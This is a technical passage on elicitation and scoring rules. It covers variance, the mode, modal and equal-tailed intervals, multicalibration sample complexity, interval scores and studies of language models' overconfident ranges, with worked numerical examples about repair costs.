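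An example shows why convexity is too weak here. Suppose a forecaster must choose between "dry", "rain", "snow" and "unclear". In the triangle of beliefs about the three kinds of weather, let the region for "unclear" be a small triangle in the middle, and divide the area around it among the other three answers. If a loss elicits these answers, "dry" and "rain" have equal expected losses on the line between their regions, and so do "rain" and "snow" on theirs. Expected losses are linear in the probabilities, so they stay equal when we extend the lines. All three answers therefore have equal expected losses where the extended lines cross, and the line between "dry" and "snow" must pass through the same point. A designer could twist the three lines slightly, like the blades of a pinwheel, so that they no longer meet at one point. Each region would still be convex, but no loss would elicit the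 answers.

With more outcomes, the geometry is hard to picture. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives a simple linear program that decides whether a division into flat-sided regions is a power diagram.

### The verdict depends on which beliefs are possible

Every result so far refers to a class of beliefs. As Ziegel points out, a feature that is not elicitable over some class is not elicitable over any larger one, so a counterexample with two or three simple beliefs can rule out elicitability for all realistic classes. But narrowing the class can make a feature elicitable.

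If outcomes are never negative, as with repair costs, each squared mean comes from only one mean. The loss (√x − y)² then elicits the squared mean, where x is the report and y is the outcome.

Variance becomes elicitable if the mean is known. Suppose the designer knows that the model's belief is a normal distribution with mean 0. The variance is then the mean of Y², and the loss (x − Y²)² elicits it. If the model believes the variance is 4, the expected loss is 32 for a report of 4 and 57 for a report of 9. The belief doesn't have to be normal, since any mixture of two beliefs with the same mean and variance also has that mean and variance.

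If the designer is wrong about the mean, the same loss elicits something other than the variance. A model that believes the mean is 3 and the variance is 4 should report 13, its expected value of Y².

Knowing that the belief is normal does not help without knowing its mean. Osband's condition still applies, because although an even mixture of two different normal distributions is never normal, a continuous mixture can be. For example, drawing a mean from a normal distribution with variance 5, and then drawing the outcome from a normal distribution around that mean with variance 4, gives a normal distribution with variance 9. If a report of 4 has a lower expected loss than a report of 9 under every normal belief with variance 4, it also has a lower expected loss under this mixture, where the true variance is 9. So no loss elicits the variance over all normal beliefs.

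When a model estimates the cost of different repairs, the mean of its belief changes from one repair to the next, and the designer seldom knows that mean. The class of beliefs on which variance is elicitable is therefore of little use for training such a model.

Restricting the class makes less difference when the report is a whole distribution. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) proves that a narrower class allows new proper scoring rules only if it also reduces the set of possible mixtures. For example, assuming that people only hold beliefs in whole percentages allows no new rules.

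The proof of Osband's condition also assumes that the loss uses one outcome per report. With two independent outcomes from the same distribution, half their squared difference has the variance as its mean, so squared error against that number elicits the variance. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) explains that, more generally, level sets can be curved, like the arches in the triangle, when the loss uses several outcomes per report. This method doesn't work for the roof example, because a given roof gets repaired only once and so provides only one outcome.

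### Checking reports by calibration

A common way to check a forecaster is to collect all the cases that received the same report and compare the report with what happened. A model's reports of the mean cost of a repair are *calibrated* if the repairs for which it reported 20 cost 20 on average, and likewise for its other reports. Reports of any other feature are calibrated if the feature, computed from the outcomes of all the cases that received the same report, equals that report.

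Pooling cases mixes their distributions, so Osband's condition matters here too. Suppose that out of 1,000 repairs, half are under warranty and cost the owner 0, and the other half cost 10. One model has read the warranties and can predict each cost with certainty. It correctly reports a variance of 0 every time, so all 1,000 cases go into one pool. That pool has a variance of 25, which makes the model appear badly wrong. Another model has not read the warranties and gives each cost a 50% chance. It reports 25 every time, which matches the pool's variance.

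If the models had reported means, neither would have looked wrong. The informed model would have reported 0 and 10, the uninformed one 5, and each report would have matched the average of its pool. A calibration check on means would neither reward nor penalise the informed model for knowing more.

Noarov and Roth (2023) proved a general version of this in *The Scope of Multicalibration*. They call a feature *sensible for calibration* if a forecaster who always reports its true value is calibrated on every dataset. If a level set is not convex, some mixture of two distributions in it falls outside it, and the truthful forecaster is miscalibrated on a dataset that combines cases from the two in those proportions. If the feature is continuous and its level sets are convex, the truthful forecaster is always calibrated. Under the conditions of Steinwart and colleagues, a feature is therefore sensible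 for calibration exactly when it is elicitable.

Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) show in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* that, under certain conditions, calibration for an elicitable feature is equivalent to having no *swap regret*. A set of reports has no swap regret if nobody could lower the total loss by replacing every report of one value, say every 20, with some other value. If the outcomes in the cases reported as 20 had a mean of 23, changing each 20 to 23 would reduce the average squared error in those cases by 9. Variance has no loss that could be used in this way.

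Calibration is a weak requirement, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a cost of 20 for every repair, while the true averages are 26 for old houses and 14 for new ones. If repairs to old and new houses are equally common, the model is calibrated. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each of a chosen set of possibly overlapping groups.

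Noarov and Roth give an algorithm that achieves this approximately for a wide range of elicitable features. It finds a group and a report value where the average of the identification function is far from zero, changes the report for those cases to the value that brings the average closest to zero, and repeats. In the example, report minus outcome averages −6 for old houses and 6 for new houses, so the algorithm raises the report for old houses to 26 and lowers the report for new houses to 14. Each correction reduces the squared error over all repairs by 18. The algorithm must stop because every correction lowers the expected loss by at least a fixed amount, and the loss cannot fall below that of the truthful forecaster. If reports can take m evenly spaced values, the number of corrections grows at most in proportion to m², and the remaining error, measured as an average square, shrinks in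 proportion to 1/m.

They also have a version for forecasts made one after another, where an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) generalises that setting from groups to functions that can give each case a weight, rather than only including or excluding it.

One remedy for the variance is to pool only cases that share both a reported mean and a reported variance. The truthful forecaster then passes, because the last term in the mixture formula is zero.

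### How much data multicalibration needs

The algorithm above needs averages for every combination of group and report value, but a developer has only a finite sample of outcomes from which to estimate them. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure error by the average gap between reports and outcomes, added up over all report values, in the worst group. They show that the number of cases a learner needs to bring this error below ε is about 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/ε² for plain calibration.

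Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 then takes on the order of a million cases instead of ten thousand. Halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much. The guarantee for the original multicalibration algorithm required about 1/ε⁷ cases.

Plain calibration takes few observations because a learner can estimate the overall average and report it for every case. Requiring calibration within groups as well can rule out this shortcut. The proof uses about 1/ε kinds of case, each with a higher probability than the last, and groups chosen so that any multicalibrated forecaster must be nearly right about most kinds. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations, so estimating 1/ε of them takes about 1/ε³.

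A learner needs the extra cases only if the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks, though even slow growth is enough. With a fixed number of groups, the learner can estimate a separate average for each combination of memberships, and 1/ε² cases again suffice. Ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, so the constant may be large. The 1/ε³ result also holds for expectiles, and for quantiles when the outcomes have bounded densities, with error measured by each feature's identification function.

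### Calibrating categories

People often act on a category instead of a number. Derr and colleagues discuss a system in Wisconsin's public schools that predicted each student's chance of graduating on time and sorted students into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The probabilities were not calibrated, but students in the high-risk category did graduate less often than those in the other categories, so the categories could still be right.

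A feature with finitely many values can be sensible for calibration without being elicitable. The pinwheel of weather answers has convex regions, so a truthful forecaster would be calibrated, but no loss elicits the answers.

Approximate calibration is also harder to define for categories, because a category is either right or wrong. In *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026) replace the category with a smoothly varying number that determines it. For example, the expected cost of a repair determines whether it counts as cheap, moderate or expensive. They prove that a suitable number and a loss that elicits it exist whenever the categories can be lined up so that each shares one straight boundary with the next and the boundaries don't meet. The most likely of three outcomes does not meet this condition,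 because the region of beliefs that favors each outcome touches the regions for both of the others.

A single number takes far less data to calibrate than several. They estimate that calibrating a report of d numbers takes about 1/ε^(d+2) cases, which matches the 1/ε³ above when d = 1. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would require about a thousand cases for one number and about ten million for five.

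A number with a small error can still give the wrong category. Suppose the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, and the question is whether the mean is at least 1.5. A forecaster who always reports 1.49 when the mean is 1.51 has a calibration error of 0.02 and gives the wrong answer every time. The category can be wrong only if the error is at least as large as the distance from the reported number to the nearest threshold. If the average absolute error is ε and every reported number is at least δ away from every threshold, the category is wrong in at most a fraction ε/δ of cases.

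That fraction applies when each pool contains a single value of the number. Checking a whole category pools cases with different values, so Finocchiaro and colleagues add a term that grows with the width of the category. The resulting bound is so loose that it allows every category to be wrong for a perfectly calibrated number that takes more than one value. Every category would in fact be right by Osband's condition, since each pool within the category has the correct feature and mixing the pools cannot change it.

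Finocchiaro and colleagues also warn that a low calibration error can be misleading. If a developer chooses a number that barely changes with the belief, its errors will be small, but the distances between its thresholds will be small too.

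## Most likely values and ranges

People who ask for a forecast often want the most likely value, or a range that should contain the truth. A reward can elicit the most likely value, or *mode*, if there are finitely many possible outcomes, but not if outcomes vary continuously. Whether a reward can elicit a range depends on how the range is defined. It can elicit the range that has a 5% chance of the outcome falling below it and a 5% chance of the outcome falling above it, but generally not the shortest range with a 90% chance of containing the truth.

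### The most likely value

With finitely many outcomes, *0-1 loss* elicits the mode. The loss is 0 if the report matches the outcome and 1 if it does not, so its expected value is one minus the probability of the reported outcome. For the repair that costs 0 with probability 0.45, 10 with probability 0.40 and 100 with probability 0.15, the expected loss is 0.55 for reporting 0, 0.60 for reporting 10 and 0.85 for reporting 100, so the best report is 0.

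Many different losses elicit the mean or a given quantile, but essentially only one elicits the mode. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) reports that every loss that elicits the mode over all beliefs about finitely many outcomes is 0-1 loss multiplied by a positive constant, plus a term that doesn't depend on the report. A reward that gives partial credit for near misses therefore doesn't elicit the mode.

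If a cost can be any real number, each exact value typically has probability zero, so 0-1 loss averages 1 for every report. The mode is then the point where the probability density is highest. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no other loss works either. The mode was the first feature known to have convex level sets without being elicitable. If two densities are both highest at 20, every mixture of them is highest at 20 too, so the mode passes Osband's test. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues does not apply because the mode is not continuous, meaning a tiny change in the probabilities can move it a long way.

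Heinrich's proof relies on densities with a tall peak that contains almost no probability. Suppose a model considers all costs between 0 and 100 about equally likely, except for a peak at 20 that is ten times as high as the rest but only 0.01 wide. The peak holds about 0.1% of the probability, yet it determines the mode. Moving it to 70 would move the mode by 50 and change almost nothing else.

*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) gives a shorter proof. If some loss S elicited the mode, reporting 20 would have a lower expected loss than reporting 70 under a belief that peaks at 20, and a higher one under a belief that peaks at 70. As both peaks narrow until they hold almost no probability, the two beliefs approach the same flat distribution, so neither report can be better under that distribution. The same is true of a flat distribution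 over any other interval. S(20, y) and S(70, y) must therefore have the same average over every interval of outcomes, which is possible only if they are equal for almost every y. But then 20 and 70 have the same expected loss under every density, including those with a mode of 20, which contradicts the assumption that S elicits the mode.

Heinrich's result relies on isolated spikes, which real beliefs seldom have. But Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler showed that the mode is not elicitable even if every belief has a continuous density with a single peak. A similar comparison works because an almost flat density can rise gently to a peak at 20 or at 70, though covering all outcomes takes more steps. The mode is elicitable if beliefs are restricted to a much narrower class, such as normal distributions, where the mode equals the mean and squared error elicits it.

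Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that the mode cannot be computed from any finite number of elicited reports, provided that the reports have identification functions. Some such condition is needed because, as Frongillo and Kash point out, the digits of a single real number could in principle encode an entire distribution.

To see how the proof works, suppose the only report is the mean. A belief has three equally narrow bumps at 10, 20 and 30, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34. Its mean is 20.4 and its mode is 20. Changing the probabilities to 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37 leaves the mean at 20.4 but moves the mode to 30, so the mean doesn't determine the mode. Each further report adds a linear condition on the probabilities of the bumps. With enough bumps of nearly equal height, the probabilities can always be changed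 to make a different bump the tallest while still satisfying all the conditions. Dearborn and Frongillo proved the same for beliefs that are mixtures of normal distributions.

A language model writes numbers with a limited number of digits, so it chooses among finitely many answers, and 0-1 loss does elicit the most likely one. However, which answer is most likely depends on the rounding. Suppose a model believes there is a 20% chance that a cost is 50, and an 8% chance for each whole number from 10 to 19. The best answer is 50 if the reward requires an exact match, but any number from 10 to 19 if it only requires the right tens digit, because those numbers have a total probability of 80%.

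### The best range of a fixed width

A *modal interval* is the range of a fixed width that is most likely to contain the outcome. A loss of 0 if the outcome is inside the reported range and 1 if it is outside elicits the modal interval, because the expected loss is the probability of a miss. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that this, too, is essentially the only loss that does so.

This loss is difficult to train on. Moving the range slightly doesn't change the loss unless one end crosses the outcome, so the gradient is zero for a network that outputs the range's position. A good range and a bad one can also have almost the same expected loss. Dearborn and Frongillo drew 10,000 values from a distribution with a broad peak near 2 and a slightly taller, narrower peak near −2. The best range of width 0.2 lies on the narrow peak and has a 4.08% chance of containing an outcome, compared with 3.99%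 for the best range on the broad peak. In 1,000 repetitions, the range that contained the most draws was closer to the narrow peak only 447 times. The expected difference was about nine draws, which is less than the typical variation from chance, and the broad peak has more places where chance can produce a high count. With a width of 0.002, the range was closer to the narrow peak 431 times.

A modal interval also conveys little about uncertainty, because the designer chooses its width. Uncertainty is reflected in the probability that the interval contains the outcome, which the model must report separately.

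### Ranges with equal tails

The *equal-tailed interval* at the 90% level runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Since the pinball loss elicits each quantile, adding two pinball losses elicits the range. Let the range run from a to b, and let α be the chance of a miss, here 0.1. If the outcome y falls inside the range, the two losses add up to

(α/2)(y − a) + (α/2)(b − y) = (α/2)(b − a).

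If y is above b, they add up to

(α/2)(y − a) + (1 − α/2)(y − b) = (α/2)(b − a) + (y − b).

An outcome below a gives the same expression with a − y as the last term. Multiplying everything by 2/α gives the *interval score*, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972:

interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance from the range to the outcome.

At the 90% level, the loss is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance from the range to the outcome, which is zero if the range contains the outcome. Suppose the model gives a range of 8 to 30 for a repair bill. If the bill is 20, the loss is the width, 22. If the bill is 33, the loss is 22 + 20 × 3 = 82.

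With these penalties, raising the upper end is worthwhile only while the chance of an outcome above it is more than 1 in 20, which is true up to the 95% quantile.

Other losses for equal-tailed intervals apply a change of scale to each pinball loss. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the interval score is essentially the only loss of this kind that treats misses above and below the range alike and stays the same when the range and the outcome shift by the same amount.

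A designer can also score several ranges together. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) evaluates forecasting systems on seven quantiles, which give a median and ranges at the 50%, 80% and 90% levels. Its *weighted interval score* combines the median's error with the interval scores of the three ranges, and equals twice the average pinball loss of the seven quantiles. The score is in the question's units, so the paper ranks systems only by comparing them on the same question.

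An honest range can contain the truth more often than its stated level if individual outcomes have positive probability. For the repair that costs 0, 10 or 100, the 5% quantile is 0 and the 95% quantile is 100, so the 90% range contains every possible outcome. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The ranges from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 3 are both correct at the 80% level, with an expected score of 3, even though the first contains the outcome 80% of the time and the second always contains it.

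### The shortest range

An equal-tailed range is longer than it needs to be when a belief is skewed. Suppose a model's belief about a cost is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, in which smaller costs are more likely than larger ones. The equal-tailed 90% range runs from 0.5 to 30.0, but the range from 0 to 23.0 is shorter and equally likely to contain the cost.

No loss elicits the shortest range over a broad class of beliefs. Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate this with two beliefs, which look like this at the 90% level:

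- Belief A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% between 2 and 5. Its shortest 90% range is 0 to 1.
- Belief B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2, and 10% between 2 and 5. Its shortest 90% range is 0 to 2.

A mixture with 99% of the weight on A and 1% on B has only 89.55% of its probability between 0 and 1, so its shortest 90% range is 0 to 2. This remains true however small the weight on B is. Expected loss changes gradually with the weights, so a loss that makes 0 to 1 strictly better than 0 to 2 under A must still do so when the weight on B is small enough. A model that minimizes expected loss would then report the wrong range.

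Like the mode, the shortest range for continuous outcomes passes Osband's test, because its level sets are convex, but it is not elicitable. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, for any level above 50%, no loss elicits it for a class that contains a bounded continuous distribution, all its shifted and stretched versions, and every mixture of these. For whole-number outcomes, no loss works even if beliefs are restricted to those with a single peak. It is not known whether a loss exists for mixtures of normal distributions.

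A designer might try penalizing the width of the range and adding the same penalty for every miss, however large. The table shows the best range under a miss penalty of 100 when the belief is an exponential distribution.

| Mean of the belief | Best range | Chance of containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 15.0 | 95% |
| 10 | 0 to 23.0 | 90% |
| 50 | 0 to 34.7 | 50% |
| 90 | 0 to 9.5 | 10% |

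Each range is the shortest for its coverage level, but that level depends on the model's belief. When the model is very uncertain, a range wide enough to be safe loses more reward for its width than a miss would, so the model does better by giving a narrow range and risking a miss. Someone who wants the shortest 90% range should instead elicit many quantiles and compute the range from them.

### Rewarding coverage alone

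*Coverage* is the share of ranges that contain the truth. If a model earns a reward whenever its range contains the truth, its best answer is a range so wide that it cannot miss. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) gives this as a reason to control the width of ranges as well as their coverage.

Rewarding a model for getting as close as possible to 90% coverage is no better. The model can give an enormous range for nine questions out of ten and a range that is bound to miss for the tenth. Its coverage is then 90%, but its answers contain no information about any of the questions.

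The interval score removes the incentive to reach 90% coverage by mixing very wide ranges with zero-width ones. If the belief about each repair is again an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, an honest 90% range has an expected score of 39.7. A model that outputs "0 to 1,000" nine times out of ten and "0 to 0" otherwise has the same coverage but a much worse expected score of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 200 = 920.

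### How often language models' ranges contain the truth

Language models' stated ranges have usually been too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested three small commercial models on 500 estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers were exponents of ten, so a range of 3 to 5 means between a thousand and a hundred thousand. On average, ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time.

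The next table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked the model for ranges and also built ranges from the probabilities it gave to each possible answer, adding the most likely answers until their total probability reached the required level. They also widened the stated ranges by a fixed amount, chosen to give the right coverage on a separate set of questions. This widening, a form of *conformal prediction*, brought coverage close to the required level.

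| Level requested | Coverage, stated | Coverage, from probabilities | Score, stated | Score, from probabilities | Score, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The model's stated ranges covered about the same share of answers whatever coverage level the researchers requested. Low coverage could mean that the model's belief is too narrow or that its report misstates the belief. Ranges built from the model's probabilities had much better coverage, which suggests that the stated ranges left out some uncertainty that the probabilities contained. At the 90% level, the ranges built from probabilities covered 22 percentage points more of the answers than the stated ranges but had a worse interval score, so coverage alone would have given the wrong ranking. Conformal prediction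 guarantees coverage only on average over similar questions, so its ranges can still be too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones.

Larger and newer models also gave 90% ranges that contained the true answer less than 90% of the time. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from earlier in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%.

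Most models' ranges covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The models did give wider ranges, relative to the answer, on questions where their estimates were further off, so the ranges carried some information about uncertainty. GPT-5.4 covered 75.3% of answers when prompted for 90% coverage, compared with 68.2% when the prompt didn't specify a coverage level.

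Qin and Andriushchenko computed the interval score on logarithms, so a range from 10 to 20 gets the same width penalty as one from 1,000 to 2,000. Taking logarithms doesn't change the honest range, because quantiles depend only on the order of outcomes. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than GPT-5.4 on this measure, although its coverage was slightly lower, at 74.6%.

### Training models to give better ranges

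Qin and Andriushchenko suggested using their score as a reward in reinforcement learning, but did not try it. The closest result comes from Park and colleagues, whose joint score for sampled answers greatly improved coverage. However, they took the ranges from the spread of those answers rather than training the model to state a range.

They also tried the pinball loss on separate numerical outputs attached to the network. These outputs predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat with a root mean squared error of 0.920, against 0.946 for a numerical output trained on squared error. These figures measure accuracy, not coverage. The joint score had a lower error than both, but most of its advantage may come from letting the model write its answers as text.

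*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* describes a reward for a model that makes predictions from tables of data, which combines a weighted interval score with five other terms, including separate ones for width and coverage. Adding terms to a score that already elicits the right range can change which range scores best. If a designer adds a second width penalty to the 90% interval score, the total penalty is 2 per unit of width, but still 20 per unit by which an outcome misses the range. Extending one end of the range then improves the expected score only while the chance of an outcome beyond that end exceeds 10%, so a model asked for a 90% range scores best by reporting its 80% range.

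## Features that can be elicited only together

No reward elicits the variance of a belief alone, but many rewards elicit it together with the mean. A large family of uncertainty measures can likewise be elicited only together with other numbers. How many numbers the model has to report depends on the measure. Variance requires two, while entropy requires as many as reporting the whole distribution.

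### Two ways to elicit the variance

The variance is the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y. Squared error elicits any mean, so a model can report a for the mean and b for the mean square, with the loss

(a − Y)² + (b − Y²)².

The designer then computes the variance as b − a². For the repair that costs 0 with probability 0.45, 10 with probability 0.40 and 100 with probability 0.15, the honest reports are a = 19 and b = 1,540, so the variance is 1,540 − 19² = 1,179.

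Subtracting two large numbers magnifies small errors. If a cost has a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 100, its mean square is 1,000,100, and overstating that by 0.01% doubles the computed variance. The two parts of the loss also differ greatly in size. With honest reports about the repair, the expected loss is 1,179 for the mean and about 12.6 million for the mean square. The designer can even them out by multiplying each part by its own positive constant, which doesn't change the best reports.

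Alternatively, the model can report the mean m and the variance v directly. The mean square is v + m², so the loss becomes

(m − Y)² + (v + m² − Y²)².

This works because each pair (m, v) corresponds to exactly one pair (a, b), and relabelling reports one-to-one doesn't affect which belief each report is best for. Osband called attention to this fact, now known as the *revelation principle*. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, use it to prove that the mean and variance are jointly elicitable for all beliefs with a finite variance. (They replace squared error with a Bregman loss that grows more slowly, since squared error on Y² also needs a finite mean of Y⁴.)

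A more obvious formula fails. A designer might score the mean with squared error, and score the variance by how well it predicts that squared error:

(m − Y)² + (v − (m − Y)²)².

For the repair, the best report under this loss is a mean of 51.4 and a variance of 2,227. Its expected loss is about 188,000, compared with 5.1 million for the honest report. A guess of 51.4 is about equally far from 0, 10 and 100, so its squared error is large but easy to predict, and the model gets a lower loss despite the bad estimate.

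### Eliciting an answer and its expected score

The variance is the lowest expected squared error that any report can achieve, which is called the Bayes risk of squared error. Frongillo and Kash (2015) proved in *On Elicitation Complexity and Conditional Elicitation* that a reward can elicit the Bayes risk of any loss together with the report that attains it.

The theorem is easiest to state with rewards. Suppose a model chooses an option a, which has a payoff X_a that depends on the outcome. The model also reports r, the payoff it expects. Its reward is

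g(r) + g′(r)(X_a − r),

where g is a strictly convex and strictly increasing function and g′ is its slope. The model can maximise its expected reward only by choosing an option with the highest expected payoff and reporting that payoff truthfully.

The proof has two steps:

1. Fix the option a, and let m be its expected payoff. The expected reward is g(r) + g′(r)(m − r), which is the height at m of the line that touches the curve g at r. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so the expected reward is less than g(m) unless r = m. The best report is therefore the true expected payoff.
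2. With that report, option a earns g(m) on average. Since g is increasing, the best option is the one with the highest m.

For example, suppose a model can recommend either patching a roof, with an expected saving of 3, or replacing it, with an expected saving of 5. For positive payoffs, g(r) = r² is strictly convex and increasing, and the reward is 2rX_a − r², where r is the reported expected saving and X_a is the actual saving from the recommended option. Recommending a patch and reporting 3 earns 9 on average. Recommending a replacement earns 25 on average with an honest report of 5, but only 16 with an exaggerated report of 8. The designer only needs to observe the payoff of the recommended option.

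Both conditions on g matter. If payoffs are negative, r² decreases as r increases, so the model would earn most by choosing the worst option. It also matters that X_a is not squared in the reward, because the expected reward then depends only on the average payoff, and the model gains nothing by making its payoff predictable. The failed formula for the variance does create an incentive to do that, because it squares the squared error.

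To elicit the variance, let a be an estimate of Y and let its payoff be X_a = −(a − Y)². The best estimate is the mean, with an expected payoff of minus the variance, so write r = −v. The function g(r) = −log(−r) is strictly convex and increasing for negative r. The reward is then

1 − log v − (a − Y)²/v.

Apart from constants, this is the log score for a normal distribution with mean a and variance v. Developers often train networks on this score. The theorem shows that it elicits the mean and variance under any belief with a finite, positive variance, even if the belief isn't normal. The table gives the expected value of the corresponding loss, log v + (a − Y)²/v, for the repair.

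| Reported mean | Reported variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1,179 (honest) | 8.07 |
| 19 | 500 | 8.57 |
| 19 | 2,500 | 8.30 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 8.14 |
| 51.4 | 2,227 | 8.71 |

Other choices of g give the same best report but can be useless in practice. Frongillo and Kash mention a loss that corresponds to g(r) = eʳ. At a variance of 1,179, its slope is e^(−1,179), which is less than 10^(−500), so a computer would round the incentive to zero.

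The theorem covers many features besides the variance. A model can report a median together with the average distance of outcomes from it, which are 10 and 18 for the repair. It can also report an expectile together with the expectile's lowest expected loss, which Frongillo and Kash call the *variantile*. For the repair, the 0.9-expectile is 63.2 and the 0.9-variantile is 476. The theorem also covers modal mass and expected shortfall, which later sections discuss.

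Frongillo and Kash took the idea from Fissler and Ziegel's loss for expected shortfall, which turned out to be a special case of it. They also credit similar results to Peter Grünwald, who worked on data compression, and to Brehmer, who arrived at his independently in a 2017 master's thesis, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*.

### How many numbers a feature needs

A distribution determines all of its features, so a designer can always elicit the whole distribution and compute any feature from it. Finocchiaro and colleagues point out that cross-entropy therefore gives access even to features that are not elicitable on their own. They also note that reports with fewer numbers can reduce the computation needed for training. It is therefore useful to know the fewest numbers from which a feature can be computed.

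Frongillo and Kash define the *elicitation complexity* of a feature as the smallest number of jointly elicited values from which the feature can be computed. It counts the outputs a network needs, not its parameters or training examples. The square of the mean has a complexity of 1, because it can be computed from the mean. The mean, the variance and the mean of the square together have a complexity of 2, because the variance can be computed from the other two.

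The definition needs to restrict the reports, because a single real number could otherwise encode a whole distribution. Suppose the probabilities of two of the three repair costs are 0.45 and 0.40. Alternating their digits gives 0.4450, from which the designer can recover both probabilities and score them with the Brier score. With infinitely many digits, this works for any probabilities, so without a restriction every feature would have a complexity of 1. But the encoded number would be a very poor target for training, because lowering it by 0.0001, to 0.4449, changes the probabilities to 0.44 and 0.49.

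Frongillo and Kash therefore count only *identifiable* reports, which have one identification function for each coordinate. A report is right exactly when all of these functions have an expected value of zero. Each function gives one linear equation in the probabilities. In the triangle of beliefs about three outcomes, one equation generally defines a line. The encoded number corresponds to a single point, which takes two equations to define, so it isn't an identifiable report with one coordinate.

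| Feature | Numbers needed | A report that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mean | 1 | The mean |
| Variance | 2 | The mean and the variance |
| Variantile | 2 | The expectile and the variantile |
| k different quantiles | k | Those quantiles |
| Entropy over n outcomes | n − 1 | The probabilities of n − 1 outcomes |
| Whole distribution over n outcomes | n − 1 | The probabilities of n − 1 outcomes |

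These values assume a sufficiently varied class of beliefs.

A reward can elicit the variance only together with the mean, because any elicited report that determines the variance must also determine the mean. Suppose two beliefs have the same such report. By Osband's condition, every mixture of them also has that report, and therefore the same variance. But if the two beliefs had different means, mixing them would add variance, so their means must be equal.

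A single identifiable number cannot determine both the mean and the variance. For each value of the number, one linear equation picks out the beliefs with that value, and those beliefs would all need to have the same mean. Fixing the mean is also one linear equation, so the two equations would pick out the same beliefs. But beliefs with the same mean can have different variances, so the number would not determine the variance.

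The first part of this argument works for any Bayes risk. If two beliefs have different best reports, no single report is best for both, so the Bayes risk of a mixture is higher than the weighted average of their Bayes risks. An elicited report that determines the Bayes risk must therefore determine the best report. A designer who obtains an honest measure of how well the model expects to do also obtains enough information to work out the model's answer.

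### Asking for one uncertainty number

*Entropy* is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy is also the expected log loss of an honest forecaster. The forecaster in the first section who gave a 70% chance of rain had an expected log loss of 0.61, which is the entropy of that belief.

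Entropy is therefore the Bayes risk of the log score, and the best report under that score is the whole distribution. By the argument above, any elicited report that determines the entropy also determines every probability. With n outcomes, such a report takes n − 1 numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1. For continuous outcomes, no finite number of identifiable reports is enough.

Like variance, entropy fails Osband's test because mixing two beliefs that disagree adds uncertainty. For example, the beliefs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) over three outcomes both have an entropy of 0.80, but their even mixture, (0.4, 0.45, 0.15), has an entropy of 1.01.

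Suppose a developer asks a model to rate its uncertainty from 0 to 100 and rewards the rating based on the outcome. No reward formula makes the best rating equal to the entropy of the model's belief, even after rescaling. If there are only two possible outcomes, one number is enough, but it has to be the probability of one of them, from which the developer can compute the entropy.

The restriction applies to rewards that depend on the outcome. A language model outputs a probability for every next token, so a developer can compute the entropy of the next token directly. It is much harder to compute the entropy of the model's belief about which of many answers is correct, because the model can express each answer in many strings of tokens.

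A less demanding approach is to ask the model for an answer and the loss it expects from that answer. If the answer consists of k numbers, the theorem shows that k + 1 numbers are enough to elicit both. The developer then has to decide which kind of error the expected loss should measure. For example, the model can report an estimate of a cost with its expected squared error, or a choice among several answers with the probability that the choice is right.

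Scoring each report against more than one outcome can also reduce how many numbers must be elicited together. With one outcome per report, eliciting the chance that two independent outcomes are the same, Σ pᵢ², takes n − 1 numbers. A loss that uses two outcomes can elicit it with one number, and can do the same for the variance. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) notes that any feature a loss can elicit from a given number of outcomes remains elicitable with more.

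### Which joint losses exist

Fissler and Ziegel extended Osband's principle from reports of a single number to reports of several. The expected loss has a slope for each number in the report. Each slope is a weighted sum of the expected values of all the identification functions, with weights that depend only on the report.

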